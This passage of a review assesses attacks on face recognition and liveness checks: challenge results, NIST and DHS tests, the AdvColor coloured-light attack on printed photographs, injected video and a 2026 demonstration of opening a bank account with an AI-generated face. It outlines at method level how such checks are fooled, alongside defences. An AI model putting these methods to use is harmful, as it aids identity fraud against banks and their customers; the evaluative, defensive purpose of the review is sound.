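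The adversarially trained entry did worst overall, slightly worse than the coin toss. The FGSM attacks raised its equal error rate by less than two percentage points, but the rate was already 39.24%, so it had little accuracy to lose. Adversarial training may not have caused the poor accuracy, because there was no version of this network without it for comparison.

### Whether dodging is easier than impersonation

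Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging was consistently easier than impersonation. The results for the blurring and restoration entries support this. Against the winning system, SI-FGSM succeeded at dodging in 14.00% of cases and at impersonation in 6.10%. This fits the geometry of embeddings, which gives a dodger more directions to choose from. Against the adversarially trained entry, however, both FGSM attacks succeeded more often at impersonation than at dodging.

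Averaging over all the attacks would exaggerate the difference between dodging and impersonation, because the organisers used the most damaging attacks, grid occlusion and the bit changes, only for dodging. These attacks damage the picture without steering it towards a chosen person, so they are poorly suited to impersonation.

The match threshold matters too, and the paper doesn't state it. If the organisers used the threshold at which the winner's two error rates on clean images were equal, about 4.1% of strangers would have matched without any perturbation, and SI-FGSM would have added only two percentage points. A bank or border agency would normally choose a much stricter threshold.

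### What kind of attacker the challenge represents

All the gradient-based perturbations came from one surrogate model, ArcFace, and the organisers did not adapt them to the entrants' defences. The low success rates therefore show resistance to perturbations transferred from that model. An attacker who knew that the system blurred its images could build a different perturbation, but nobody tried this in the challenge. PI-FGSM was also one of the ten attacks in the training data, so only three of the four test attacks were new to the entrants.

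The entries were also less accurate than the best commercial systems. The winner's equal error rate on clean images was 4.11%, while the leading algorithm in NIST's verification test missed far fewer genuine matches at a much stricter threshold. A more accurate network might recognise more faces behind a grid of lines, but the challenge gives no direct evidence about commercial systems.

### Detecting altered images

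In a separate part of the challenge, entrants built detectors to tell altered images from clean ones. The main measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

The winning detector, PerturbationNet, reached 0.9995. This small network learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, and it adds up the ten scores to decide whether an image is altered. It missed 0.19% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. A second version missed 0.16% of altered images but wrongly flagged 16.98% of clean ones.

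Team-Roma's detector examined each image together with compressed, greyscale and other processed copies. It flagged only 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.73% of altered ones. Its AUC was 0.9888 overall but 0.7730 on grid occlusion, which adds black lines that a person would notice immediately. The training attacks included nothing like a grid, so the detector had probably learned to detect fine noise. Two other teams' detectors had AUCs above 0.93 on the same attack.

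An overall AUC can hide a failure like this. Grid occlusion seems to account for about 11,000 of the 264,000 altered images in the hidden set, or 4%. Tremoço and colleagues attribute the detector's high miss rate of 8.73% to grid occlusion. But if they tested the detector on the whole set, missing every grid image would explain just under half of that rate, so it must have missed other attacks as well.

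### Masks and photographs in front of the camera

Holding a photograph of another person up to the camera is a presentation attack, as is wearing a realistic mask. A detector trained to find altered pixels may not help against these attacks. Developers call the defence presentation attack detection, anti-spoofing or a liveness check. Active checks require an action such as blinking or turning the head, while passive checks only examine the picture or video.

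For NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers. The test used about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. For each case, the table gives the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures. The best algorithm varied, so no single algorithm achieved all of these results.

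| Attack | Missed when used for impersonation | Missed when used for dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| An attack NIST did not name ("type 4") | 13% | 62% |

The zoomed-in pictures did not show the edge of the paper or tablet or the person's hands. Every algorithm made more errors on these pictures, and some made many more. This suggests that the algorithms rely partly on the surroundings to recognise a fake. Combining the scores of four accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

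More recent tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a series called the Remote Identity Validation Rally, also found large differences between products. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, liveness checks did better than checks of identity documents but far worse than face matching. DHS tested six active systems and 12 passive ones. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that one of the active systems missed no attacks.

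### Coloured light on a printed photograph

A liveness check is usually a neural network that classifies pictures as genuine or fake, so it has the weaknesses of other classifiers. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvColor, an attack that exploits these weaknesses by shining coloured light on a printed photograph of the target. The photograph already shows the right person, so the attacker doesn't need to move its embedding closer to the target's. The light only has to make the liveness check accept the print without spoiling the image quality or the face match.

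The perturbation is clearly visible but very simple. Three numbers describe a colour, so AdvColor can search for a suitable one using only the liveness check's decisions. Cao and colleagues averaged the results over simulated changes in angle, brightness and position, as the designers of printed patches did.

In the laboratory, the liveness check accepted 7% of the printed photographs under ordinary light and 96% under the most effective arrangement of coloured light. The reported success rate against the whole system, which also includes a quality check and face matching, was 88%. However, the paper defines this rate as a share of the pictures that had already passed the liveness and quality checks. If that definition is right, at most about 84% of all the pictures passed every stage.

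Two commercial liveness checks were much harder to fool, accepting 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 pictures. Cao and colleagues had limited access to these products, so they used random colours instead of searching for the best ones. They gave no figures for the same prints under ordinary light. The products had further protections, such as requiring the picture to include the area around the face, which could reveal the edge of the paper. One product was very sensitive to the lighting and often rejected pictures before the liveness check began.

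Cao and colleagues tested ten existing defences. With eight of them, including two kinds of adversarial training, the liveness check had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.62 on a mixture of clean and coloured pictures. The other two tried to detect the attack, and the better one had an AUC of 0.71. The researchers' own defence, ColorAT, trains the check on the most damaging colour for each small batch of pictures. It was much less effective when the attacker adapted to it. The retrained check misclassified only 19% of pictures in randomly chosen colours, but when AdvColor searched again against this check, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 100% before the retraining. The new search took more than 33,000 queries on average, up from about 24,000.

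### Visible attacks and the industry survey

The usual limit on a perturbation assumes that an attacker wants to hide it from people, but there may be nobody at an unattended door to notice a coloured light. Cao and colleagues therefore surveyed 40 people who said they worked in the industry, showing them examples of attacks with a strict limit on pixel changes and attacks without one, such as patches, colour changes and AdvColor. Of the respondents, 78% considered the attacks without a limit more harmful in the real world, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. They cared most about whether an attack needed only cheap equipment and could produce many altered images quickly. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

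The survey is weak evidence about how often such attacks happen, because Cao and colleagues recruited the respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to rate the researchers' own attack alongside others. More than half of the respondents also warned against underestimating attacks with small perturbations. But the main argument doesn't depend on the survey. If nobody looks at the image, the attacker gains little from the effort of making a perturbation invisible.

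### A bank account and a station watchlist

In 2026, Jake Moore, a cybersecurity adviser at the security company ESET, demonstrated attacks on complete systems. ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity, reports that he used an AI-generated face to open an account at a real bank, whose identity check accepted the invented person as real. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026) adds that he used a doctored identity document and fed a false video into the liveness check. Moore closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked the method.

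In another demonstration, Moore had himself added to a face recognition watchlist at London's Waterloo Station, then walked through the monitored area while software replaced his face in the camera feed with that of the actor Tom Cruise. The system did not flag him. The two accounts differ on what a human observer would have seen. WeLiveSecurity reports that anyone watching would have seen Cruise, while Biometric Update reports that the picture looked normal to human operators.

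A face swap replaces the identity in a picture, whereas a small perturbation leaves the person recognizable to people but causes the network to produce the wrong embedding. After a good face swap, the picture shows a different face, so a matcher that finds no resemblance to Moore is correct about that picture. At the bank, a matcher could correctly find that the invented face in the video resembled the one on the false document. Adversarial training would not prevent either deception, because the false information entered the system before matching began.

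The station test required control of the video between the camera and the matcher. An ordinary passer-by doesn't have that access, so the test doesn't show that people can evade a watchlist just by running an app on their phone. Neither account includes how many times Moore tried or whether the system recognised him without the face swap. The bank test is more worrying, because customers who open accounts remotely use their own devices, which the bank does not control.

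### Injected images

An injection attack feeds false images into a system in place of the camera's signal. It can defeat a presentation check because there is no paper edge, screen or mask to find. Ngan and colleagues explain that software on a personal device may not be able to tell a virtual camera from a physical one. A defence therefore has to establish where the video came from as well as what it shows.

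Moore thinks simple requests to blink or turn the head are no longer useful against AI-generated video. His view is consistent with the perfect detection rate of one active system in the DHS test, because that test covered presentation attacks. According to Biometric Update, he recommends combining face recognition with other evidence, such as the customer's location, a trusted device and a passkey (a cryptographic login stored on the device). An attacker with a convincing video would still need to defeat each of these separately.

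Testing laboratories have begun to treat injection attacks as a separate problem from presentation attacks. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* (2026), an expert named Allgrove describes presentation attack detection as fairly mature and effective, which is more favourable than the DHS results suggest. The article calls injection attacks the industry's main fear in 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the laboratory iBeta now tests products against a European standard published in 2025. An international standard should follow in 2027.

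Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that a product from Idemia Public Security stopped every injection attack in a laboratory test. As with the IJCB challenge, this result covers only the attacks that the testers chose. DHS plans to widen its own tests to include deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*.

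### What NIST tests

NIST's evaluations cover only part of this range. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, April 2025) lists tests of verification, identification, telling twins apart, recognising faces in video, morph detection, presentation attack detection, age estimation and image quality, but none for injection attacks or adversarial perturbations. The 2023 test of presentation attack detection also excluded injected images, active checks and special hardware such as infrared sensors.

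Grother planned to restart the presentation attack test in the second half of 2025 with new data. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025, lists verification, identification, morph detection, image quality and age estimation as open to repeat submissions, but not presentation attacks. NIST has since added a test of whether software can recover the original faces from a morph.

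Other recent changes concern ordinary accuracy. NIST's September 2026 verification results still showed differences between demographic groups, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to its identification test to first reach a minimum accuracy in verification, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.
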